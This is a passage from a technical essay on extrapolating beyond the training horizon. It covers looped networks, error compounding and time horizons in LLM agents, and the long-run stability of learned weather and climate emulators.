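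Recall alone isn't always enough, so under the theory the state should also be rescaled after each repetition, which makes stable resting states easier to find in training. Performance in the experiments followed the theory's predictions. But a stable answer can be wrong, and Labovich cites earlier work in which stable networks with recall failed on problems unlike those in training.

### Learning when to stop

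A network can also become less sensitive to the number of repetitions if that number varies during training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of choosing the number. All the networks had recall, and they were trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols or digits and tested on lengths from 20 to 60.

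In the learned version, a small extra component assigns a probability to each possible number of repetitions. During training, the network picks a number at random according to these probabilities and produces its output after that many repetitions. Training raises the probability of numbers that lead to smaller errors. In testing, the network uses the most likely number.

The table gives the average accuracy on the longer inputs when each network follows its own stopping rule. An answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

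| Repetitions in training | Binary addition | Nested brackets | Listing distinct symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 18% | 52% | 24% | 33% |
| Equal to the input's length | 14% | 34% | 65% | 44% |
| Input's length plus or minus up to 5, at random | 30% | 85% | 69% | 54% |
| Learned random stopping | 39% | 93% | 78% | 41% |

Learned stopping did best on three of the four tasks. It also made results more consistent between training runs. On addition, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.9 when the number of repetitions always equalled the input's length. But even with the best number of repetitions for each sum, chosen in hindsight, average accuracy on addition stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits.

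Stopping at the wrong time caused many of the other networks' errors. When Kuo and colleagues chose the best number of repetitions for each input in hindsight, networks trained with 20 repetitions listed the distinct symbols correctly 66% of the time, instead of 24%. Networks with a fixed schedule often had the right answer for only a few repetitions before changing it. Random schedules made the answers settle sooner and stay the same for longer.

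These schedules always use the final answer as the target, unlike random stopping in the market-making example. Training therefore rewards a network for reaching the answer early and keeping it.

But the network can learn to keep a wrong answer. On copying, learned stopping gave very consistent results between runs and lost little accuracy from stopping at the wrong time, yet it was right only 41% of the time. A predictor of long reflection could likewise settle on a wrong forecast.

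### Thousands of repetitions

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) report the longest runs so far in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They found that noisy updates can overwrite correct deductions and even undo finished solutions, and that the damage is hard to repair in later repetitions. To address this, they changed the residual connections, which carry information past a layer so that the layer doesn't have to reproduce it. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, the new network kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps.

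This is strong evidence that repeating a learned step doesn't necessarily cause overthinking. But the network was still improving, so at least some of its answers were still changing and it hadn't fully converged. Sudoku grids also stay the same size however hard the puzzle is, so the result doesn't show whether the network could handle the longer inputs that disrupted the matched network.

Large language models with loops use far fewer repetitions, partly because repeating a model's layers N times takes about N times as much compute in training. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 20 billion weights and repeated each layer only twice, because further repetitions brought much smaller gains. Huginn, an earlier model with 3.5 billion weights, uses 32 repetitions. Labovich reports that Huginn's performance levels off beyond the number of repetitions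 used in training.

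## Language models and agents on longer tasks

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to complete a task. Its work is a kind of rollout, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. An agent can fail a long task because of one early mistake, much as the looped networks rarely recovered after losing track of a walk.

### Small error rates over many steps

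Suppose each step succeeds with probability p as long as all earlier steps have succeeded, and the agent never repairs an error. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time |
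|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets an agent finish tasks about ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that single-step tests can hide progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks small on such a test, even though it lets the agent finish much longer tasks.

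Correcting errors also lets agents complete longer tasks. If an agent catches 90% of its errors before they do any harm, a 99% success rate per step is effectively 99.9%. An agent can also recover after going off track. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of getting back, the probability that it is on track settles at 0.1 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 91%. It is then about as likely to finish a million-step task on track as a hundred-step one.

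An error rate that rises during the task has the opposite effect. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, the agent has a 50% chance of completing about 108 steps, compared with 693 if the rate stays at 0.1%.

### Failure rates per minute of human work

The steps of a real task are hard to count, so researchers often measure its length by how long people take to do it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI, has skilled people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

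Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent that hasn't failed yet may have the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If this chance, called the hazard rate, is constant, the 50% time horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task would then have a 25% chance of completing one twice as long.

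The model also predicts that the horizon at 80% reliability should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first analysis, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 25%. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were. The exponential curve fitted the agents' results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter.

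Human success rates fell more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant hazard rate would give about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he gets this by halving the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of squaring it.) This might be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord pointed out that the human data mix people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

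Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, called a Weibull curve. In terms of the 50% horizon T, the success rate on a task of length t is:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

The fitted hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls with length if κ is below 1, and rises with length if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard rate probably isn't constant.

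The value of κ makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon. The table shows the formula's results for a 50% horizon of two hours.

| | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 12-minute tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Length completed 99% of the time | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | Less than 0.1 seconds |

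### Why the curve doesn't show what happens within a task

Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that a falling curve of this kind can arise when the hazard rate is constant within every task but some tasks are harder than others. The curve therefore does not by itself show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task.

Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average success rate is 60% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard rate, 60% at one hour would mean 36% at two hours and 13% at four. The slower decline comes entirely from the easy tasks, which make up most of the successes on longer tasks.

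Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the fitted κ is below 1, the curve is compatible with a hazard rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these cases.

Running each task more than once can help show whether the hazard rate changes within tasks. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed with probability (0.9² + 0.3²) / 2, or 45%. This equals the success rate on two-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard rate, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run. The hazard rate rises within tasks if both runs succeed more often than a single run of a task twice as long, and falls if they succeed less often.

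Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising rate. However, the test assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task and that difficulty per hour doesn't otherwise depend on length. METR records only whether an agent completed the whole task, so its data generally can't be used to check this assumption.

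### Carrying out a plan that the model already has

Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring every step. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model doesn't have to plan or remember any facts. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "river" is −40 and "table" is 12, the total after both words is −28.

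The researchers use two main measures of success, step accuracy and horizon length. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a given update is correct, even if the total was already wrong. For example, a model that has −30 instead of −28 and adds 5 to get −25 has made a correct step. Horizon length is the first step at which fewer than half of the runs are still free of errors.

With one word per turn and no written-out reasoning, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B (32 billion weights), had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones also had all the information they needed.

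The per-step error rate also rose during the run. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, so a longer text alone caused some errors. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, which makes another wrong answer likely after a series of wrong ones.

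Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 if their earlier answers were correct, but they still did worse when those answers contained errors. Asking models to check their earlier work didn't reliably help. Removing older turns from the text did, though this works only when the model doesn't need them, as in the running-total task, where the latest total is enough.

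Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models tested. At turn 100, these models were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their training rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, which may explain the difference. The models also couldn't see their earlier reasoning when they started each turn, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned.

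In another test, models received all the words at once and had to give only the final total. Without written-out reasoning, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. With reasoning, the models of 2025 differed widely in how many numbers they could add with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
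| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps, assuming a constant error rate and no corrected errors. Adding numbers has a shortcut of fixed depth, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which probably has none. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, but with reasoning they again managed many more steps.

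Self-conditioning may affect more realistic agents too. The researchers read descriptions of failed runs on three existing tests and looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test with household tasks. These figures are rough because it is often unclear which step was wrong.

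### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao's experiments show that steps can get harder just because more steps follow them. The experiments use a form of the multiplier-list task used with looped networks. A model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies by the next number in one list, adds the next number in the other, and reports the result. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, so any difference in performance on those 24 steps must come from the longer task.

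The first experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with 100 tasks and eight runs at each length. The model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in 72% when it continued to step 48. In a later experiment with different settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the shorter task and 13.4% in the longer one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop: its success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps.

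For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists in the prompt caused most of the difference, although they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, they caused about half of it. Similarly, adding relations to the end of a list disrupted the looped networks' work on earlier steps.

When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting number, its failure rate was about as low as on a short task, so the second half was not harder in itself. But a user would need to know the correct halfway result to restart the model this way.

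These findings make METR's curve weaker evidence of what happens within a task. If the opening steps of long tasks are harder than those of short tasks, the curve will fall faster with length than we would expect from the error rate within a single run. Zhao tested only two small models on one artificial task, so the size of this effect for agents doing real work is unknown.

### A million steps without an error

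In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used language models to complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. An agent that never corrected its errors would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to solve it more than half the time.

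The researchers split the work so that each call to a model produced one move. The prompt contained the strategy and the current position, but not the whole history, so earlier mistakes couldn't influence later answers through the text. For every move, they collected answers until one led every other by a set number of votes. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong.

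Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with a lead of k votes with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99% and k is 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 34%. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks don't need many more votes per step.

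This shows that unreliable steps can add up to a reliable long process, but the result depends on conditions that many tasks don't meet. The researchers knew in advance how to break the puzzle into moves, and every move had one right answer that a model could find from a short description. Splitting human reflection into steps like these would be much harder. As in self-training, voting also can't remove mistakes that most of the answers share.

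### Agents trained on short tasks

These experiments tested existing models, and the lengths of the tasks those models were trained on are largely unknown. Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly in *IterResearch*. They trained an agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web, with a limit of 32 rounds per question, and then tested it with limits of up to 2,048 rounds.

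Most research agents keep everything they have read and written in one growing text. The text eventually becomes too long for the model, and early mistakes and irrelevant pages remain in it. After each round, IterResearch deletes everything except the question, the model's latest report on its findings, and its last action with the result. In the next round, the model thinks, rewrites the report and chooses its next action, such as a search or a final answer.

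Suppose an agent is looking for a scientist who studied in two particular cities. After 20 searches, its report might list four candidates, three of them already ruled out, and the checks remaining for the fourth. The next round starts from this report instead of the 20 pages of results. The model's input at round 500 can therefore be much like its input at round 20.

On BrowseComp, a collection of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, accuracy rose from 15.2% with a limit of 32 rounds to 42.5% with a limit of 2,048. The paper also reports 50.1% for the higher limit on a subset of 200 questions, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, many of the additional correct answers probably came from runs longer than any in training, because a run that reaches its limit ends without the agent choosing to answer.

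Although the limit was raised 64-fold to 2,048 rounds, the agent used an average of only 80.1, about 2.5 times the training limit. Most of the improvement came as the limit increased from 16 to 128 rounds. The results therefore give strong evidence that the agent can continue somewhat past its training horizon, but much weaker evidence about runs of a thousand rounds or more.

Rewriting the report seems to be an important reason for the agent's success. With the same training data, IterResearch scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, while an agent that kept its whole history scored 25.4%, even though that agent could use a longer context. The method also helped models without additional training. OpenAI's o3 scored 12.7 percentage points higher with it than with a standard method that keeps the full history, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 19.2 points higher.

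Late rounds can differ from early ones even when the report's length is limited. If the agent writes down a false conclusion and deletes the evidence, it may build on that conclusion in later rounds with no way to notice the error. A long investigation can also lead to questions that never came up in training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation depends on late rounds having similar contents to earlier ones.

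Another approach is to make the training tasks longer. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 106 billion weights to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, which can take around 12 hours. They started with recordings of a stronger model doing this work, which were too long for the agent to process at once. The researchers therefore cut the recordings into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper at the start of each. After this training, the agent's average number of turns per task rose from 115 to 733.

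The agent then practised on its own, and a second model graded its work. The researchers raised the time limit from two hours to four and then six:

| Training stage | Average score on PaperBench |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 |
| After training on the recordings | 55.9 |
| After practice with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| After practice with a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| After practice with a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

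KLong improved at every stage of training on PaperBench, which tests how well agents reproduce research papers. But each longer time limit also came with more practice, so the results don't show how much the longer limits contributed. Most of the gain came from training on recordings, which included long runs from the start. KLong is therefore evidence that developers can train agents on longer tasks, but it doesn't show that agents can handle tasks much longer than those in their training.

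The practice helped less on other tasks. The number of solved problems rose from 304 to 314 out of 500 on a test of fixing software bugs, from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a difficult command-line test, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a security test.

The self-training experiments with addition and mazes also increased the length gradually, but the network supplied its own answers to the longer problems. KLong needed a stronger model that could already do the long task and a way to grade the results, and neither exists for three years of human reflection.

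### What METR's time horizons measure

In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon grew at about the same rate but was four to six times shorter. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5, from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

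The warning is necessary because METR has too few long and difficult tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A larger collection, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), still had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. When a model succeeds on almost everything, its 50% horizon depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting method reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

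Even with a precise time horizon, we can't tell how far a model can extrapolate without knowing the longest tasks in its training, which developers mostly don't disclose. A model with a ten-hour horizon would be extrapolating by a factor of ten if its longest training tasks took people an hour, but not at all if they took several days. The growth in time horizons could come from better extrapolation, longer training tasks or both.

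Human working time also differs from the number of steps. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people and often write a whole program in one go. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so a model may fail an eight-hour task because it lacks a skill that shorter tasks didn't need. METR excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

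A model that often fails at long tasks may still do at least as well as people, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR usually reports horizons at a fixed success rate instead of comparing models with people at each task length.

### Forecasting whether a run will succeed

The experiments above measure how well models complete long tasks. Forecasting whether they will complete them is a separate problem, and the simplest approach is to fit a curve. Different curves give nearly the same forecast near the 50% horizon but diverge for very short or very long tasks. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under Hamilton's Weibull curve as under METR's, though both curves fit the data about equally well.

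Projecting from an average per-step success rate can also go wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an average of 61% per step and projects that agents will complete 42% of eight-step tasks and 24% of hundred-step tasks. If every step had a 61% chance of success, agents would complete about 2% of the eight-step tasks and almost none of the hundred-step tasks. The projections presumably average over models or tasks with very different success rates, like the easy and hard tasks in the earlier example. The paper also advises users to expect worse results than it projects, because the failure rate rose as runs got longer.

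Task length alone leaves out a lot of information that helps predict whether a run will succeed. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the length would give every run about a 50% chance of success, with an average squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who also knew how often GPT-5 succeeds on each task would have an average squared error of at most about 0.08.

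A model might be able to supply some of this information by judging a task before starting it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) by asking language models how likely they were to succeed. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, even though they had more evidence of how the work was going. Reasoning models did no better than other models.

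These results concern forecasts at different points within a task, so they don't show whether forecasts are less accurate for longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

The per-step formula suggests that a forecaster's accuracy needn't fall steadily with task length. Suppose an agent's success rate per step is 99%, but a forecaster thinks it is 99.5%. For a ten-step task, the forecast chance of success is 95% and the true chance is 90%. The gap is largest at about 138 steps, where the forecast is 50% and the true chance is 25%. At 1,000 steps, both are below 1%, so the forecaster is almost certain to be right that the run will fail. But to predict the endpoint, the forecaster would also need to know which wrong answer the agent will end up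 with, and the formula doesn't provide that.

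## Learned physical simulators run past their training horizon

A physical simulator calculates a system's next state, such as tomorrow's atmosphere, from its current one. Traditional simulators do this by solving equations from physics. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on records of the system. Developers usually train it on one or a few time steps at a time, then run it for thousands. Some learned simulators of the atmosphere can run without breaking down for more than 100,000 times as long as the longest forecast in their training, a far larger factor than agents have achieved. But a simulator can run indefinitely and still be wrong about the system's long-run behaviour.

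### How errors build up in a rollout

One-step training uses only real states as inputs, but a rollout feeds the model's own slightly wrong outputs back in as inputs. Each error makes the next input less like the training data, so the next error tends to be larger. This can lead to physically impossible states or values that grow without limit (Massy, Shamekh and colleagues, 2026, *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems*).

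Suppose three models each add an error of 0.01 at every step. The first also increases the error from earlier steps by 10%, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third reduces it by 10%.

| Steps | Error if the model magnifies earlier errors | Error if it leaves them unchanged | Error if it partly removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
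| 100 | 1,378 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A one-step test can't distinguish these models, because their first errors are the same size.

Errors don't always grow as fast as in the second column. In *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025) gave language models the recorded states of simple physical systems as lists of numbers and had them continue the lists. The errors grew roughly as a power of the number of steps, as in some traditional numerical methods, rather than exponentially.

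### Keeping a rollout stable

One remedy is to add noise to the inputs during training. Suppose a quantity in the record goes from 10.0 to 9.0. The developers give the model 10.2 as the input but keep 9.0 as the target. After many examples with different disturbances, the model learns to bring slightly wrong states back towards realistic ones, as in the last column of the table. Too much noise does harm, because 10.2 might also be a real state that leads to 9.3, and the model then learns to ignore the difference between 10.0 and 10.2.

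Developers can also train a model on its own errors instead of artificial ones. ACE2.5-ERA5, an atmosphere model from the Allen Institute for AI, works in daily steps and is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) first trained the model to predict one day ahead. They then trained it on three-day rollouts, comparing all three predicted days with ERA5.

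The training adjusts each day's prediction only for that day's error. Otherwise, the network might learn to get the first day wrong in a way that improves its prediction for the third. An older model, ACE2-ERA5, produced faint bands in its humidity forecasts when trained without this restriction.

Longer training rollouts can also blur forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. Forecasting 20 mm for one town and none for the other gives an average squared error of 400, summed over both towns. Forecasting 10 mm for both gives 200. Training on squared error therefore favours moderate rain in both towns over a realistic storm, and the storm's position becomes less certain the further ahead the model predicts.

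Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that this may be one reason why FuXi, a weather model trained on rollouts of up to 13 days, produces smooth forecasts. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain to the Dubai area in 12 hours. FuXi forecast up to 44 mm one day ahead but only up to about 25 mm five days ahead.

Blurred states are also unlike the real states in the training data, so they can add to the drift. In ArchesWeatherGen, one network makes a smooth prediction for the next day, and a second restores the missing detail by generating the difference between that prediction and a realistic state. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned atmosphere models and found that ArchesWeatherGen tended to underestimate day-to-day variation the least.

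ACE2.5 takes random numbers as input at every step, so it can produce several realistic outcomes from the same state. Its training score rewards outcomes that are distributed like the real ones and have the right amount of detail at every spatial scale. When McGibbon and colleagues left out the part of the score for spatial detail, small-scale noise spread through the rollouts and the error in ten-year average temperatures rose from 0.20 to 0.94 °C. With the full score, ACE2.5 keeps 86% of the recorded variation in rainfall at the smallest scales, compared with 36% for ACE2-ERA5.

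Built-in conservation laws prevent another kind of drift. The total mass of dry air in the atmosphere barely changes, but a neural network's output won't necessarily keep it constant. A model that lost 0.001% of the air per day would lose about 97% of it in 1,000 years. ACE2 and ACE2.5 therefore correct each output so that the totals for dry air and moisture balance.

### Chaos and the limit on exact forecasts

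The atmosphere is chaotic, like the Lorenz system, so even a simulator with almost no errors of its own eventually diverges from the atmosphere's actual path. Suppose forecast errors double every two days. After 20 days they have doubled ten times and are 2^10, or 1,024, times as large, so an error of 0.01 °C in today's temperature becomes an error of about 10 °C. Long-run statistics, such as the share of rainy days in a typical year, can still be predictable.

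Once the exact weather can no longer be predicted, forecasting the average and simulating realistic weather are different goals. Far enough ahead, a realistic simulated day and the real day are like two random draws from the same climate, so the simulated day's mean squared error is twice that of a forecast of the average, the same ratio as in the storm example. This partly explains why a single ACE2.5 forecast looks worse than one from ACE2-ERA5, an older model with smoother forecasts. Five days ahead, the typical error in the height of a standard pressure level was 63 metres for ACE2.5 and 40 metres for ACE2-ERA5. Averaging nine ACE2.5 forecasts removed most of the gap.

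### When the long-run statistics are right

A simulator's long-run statistics can only be right if they settle at all. Massy and colleagues define a learned simulator as stable if it has exactly one long-run distribution of states and approaches it from every starting state. They then design a network that is guaranteed to be stable. Let V be 1 plus the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the state. The network's structure ensures that, on average:

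V at the next step ≤ a × V now + c

Here, a and c are fixed numbers and a is less than 1. For example, if a is 0.37 and c is 10, a state with a V of 1,000 leads to an average V of at most 380 after one step, about 151 after two, and about 16 in the long run, so values can't keep growing. A little randomness at every step ensures there is only one long-run distribution.

The network remained stable on Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere with fast and slow variables, while similar networks without the constraint became unstable. It also accurately predicted how an outside force changes the average and spread of the system's states.

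A stable simulator can still have the wrong distribution. A model that ignored its input and always produced random numbers near zero would satisfy the condition above. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) reports that learned versions of chaotic systems settle into long-run distributions that can differ from the true ones. Training a standard method on noisy data made the difference larger.

A standard result in probability theory limits how large this difference can be. Let ε be the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities. Let ρ be the largest share of a difference between two distributions that can survive one step of the true process. Each step adds an error of at most ε and keeps at most a share ρ of the earlier error, so the long-run distributions differ by at most:

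ε + ρε + ρ²ε + … = ε / (1 − ρ)

Suppose a region alternates between wet and dry periods. Each day, a dry period has a 10% chance of ending and a wet period has a 30% chance. In the long run, the region is wet 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25% of the time. A model that has learned 11% instead of 10% would predict about 27%, a small error. Since ρ is 0.6, the formula limits this error to 2.5 percentage points.

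If the true daily chances are instead 0.1% and 0.3%, the region is still wet 25% of the time, but each period lasts much longer. A model with the same one-percentage-point error, 1.1% instead of 0.1%, is wet about 79% of the time. With ρ at 0.996, the formula gives no useful limit. Good one-step accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model gets the statistics of slow changes right, because those changes contribute very little to the one-step error.

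Developers can train a simulator to match long-run statistics. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) divides the possible states into cells and trains a model to spend the right share of time in each. This doesn't penalize the model for losing the exact path of a chaotic system, but it requires records that already show the long-run distribution.

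### From 15-day forecasts to 1,000-year runs

Learned weather models have become competitive with the best physics-based ones at forecasting exact conditions up to about two weeks ahead. McGibbon and colleagues compared a six-hourly version of ACE2.5 with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states or random inputs, used to show the range of likely outcomes. ACE2.5's error score was 4% to 27% higher than the ensemble's at five days, depending on the quantity, and 1% to 3% higher at 15 days. GenCast, a learned model built for weather forecasting, did better than both throughout. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for tropical cyclones from 2023 to 2025, forecasts from Google's WeatherNext Cyclones were as accurate as those that leading operational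 models made at least a day later.

Climate runs continue long after this kind of accuracy is gone. Learned models that replace slower climate simulators are known as emulators, and several have run for decades or centuries:

| Emulator | Longest rollout in training | Length of run | Run length divided by training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.5-ERA5 | 3 days | 1,000 years | About 122,000 |
| DLESyM | 1 day | 46 years | About 17,000 |
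| NeuralGCM, coarse version | 5 days | 40 years | About 2,900 |

All four versions of ACE2.5 that McGibbon and colleagues trained from different starting weights were stable for 1,000 years, whereas the accuracy of transformers trained on addition varied widely with the starting weights when they were given longer sums. In every 1,000-year run, the trend in the average amount of water in the atmosphere was below 0.2% of the total. NeuralGCM was less reliable. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) notes that only 22 of 37 runs stayed stable for 40 years. In later experiments with NeuralGCM, researchers held the global average surface pressure fixed to keep the runs stable.

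The factor of 122,000 is close to the factor of 158,000 between ten minutes and three years of thought. But ACE2.5's short training examples came from about 70 years of weather, so together they covered most of the states the model would reach in a long run. The 1,000-year run also repeated the average conditions of 1991 to 2020 every year. Records of ten-minute deliberations, by contrast, might not contain the thoughts people have in their third year of thinking.

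The atmosphere emulators also received sea surface temperatures from outside the model throughout each run, which keeps the air above the oceans close to realistic conditions. This can't be the only reason for stability, because *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) cites an atmosphere emulator connected to an ocean emulator that produced realistic results for more than a century. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026) describes an ocean emulator intended for 30-day forecasts. In a single run, it still had 86% of the reference simulation's near-surface kinetic energy after 180 days, compared with 66% for a seasonal average, so it hadn't collapsed into a smooth average state.

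Many of the long-run statistics are accurate. Given observed ocean temperatures, ACE2.5 kept the global average temperature between 1940 and 2020 within 0.05 °C of the record and produced days with more than 100 mm of rain about as often as they occur in reality. Henn and colleagues found that most of the emulators they compared had smaller average errors than a leading physics-based model, although the emulators had trained on the same reconstruction used to measure those errors.

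ACE2.5 simulated slow variations less accurately. Its global temperature varied too little from year to year, even though the spread of its forecasts was right for the first two weeks. More training on one-step forecasts improved the weather forecasts but, in some versions, worsened the simulated climate over several decades. A developer who chose the version with the best short forecasts could therefore get a worse long-run simulator.

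### Warmer climates

Emulators may reproduce past warming for the wrong reasons. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily over the whole record, so a network can use it to infer the date. McGibbon and colleagues repeated ACE2.5's historical runs with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level but with the same warming oceans. The simulated warming from 1980 to 2019 fell to about half the recorded trend. They considered this drop too large, because warmer oceans should warm the land even if carbon dioxide stays the same.

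In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) found an even clearer case in ACE2-ERA5, where warming over land disappeared when they fixed carbon dioxide. Physics-based models with fixed carbon dioxide and other pollutants still produced about two-thirds of their usual land warming.

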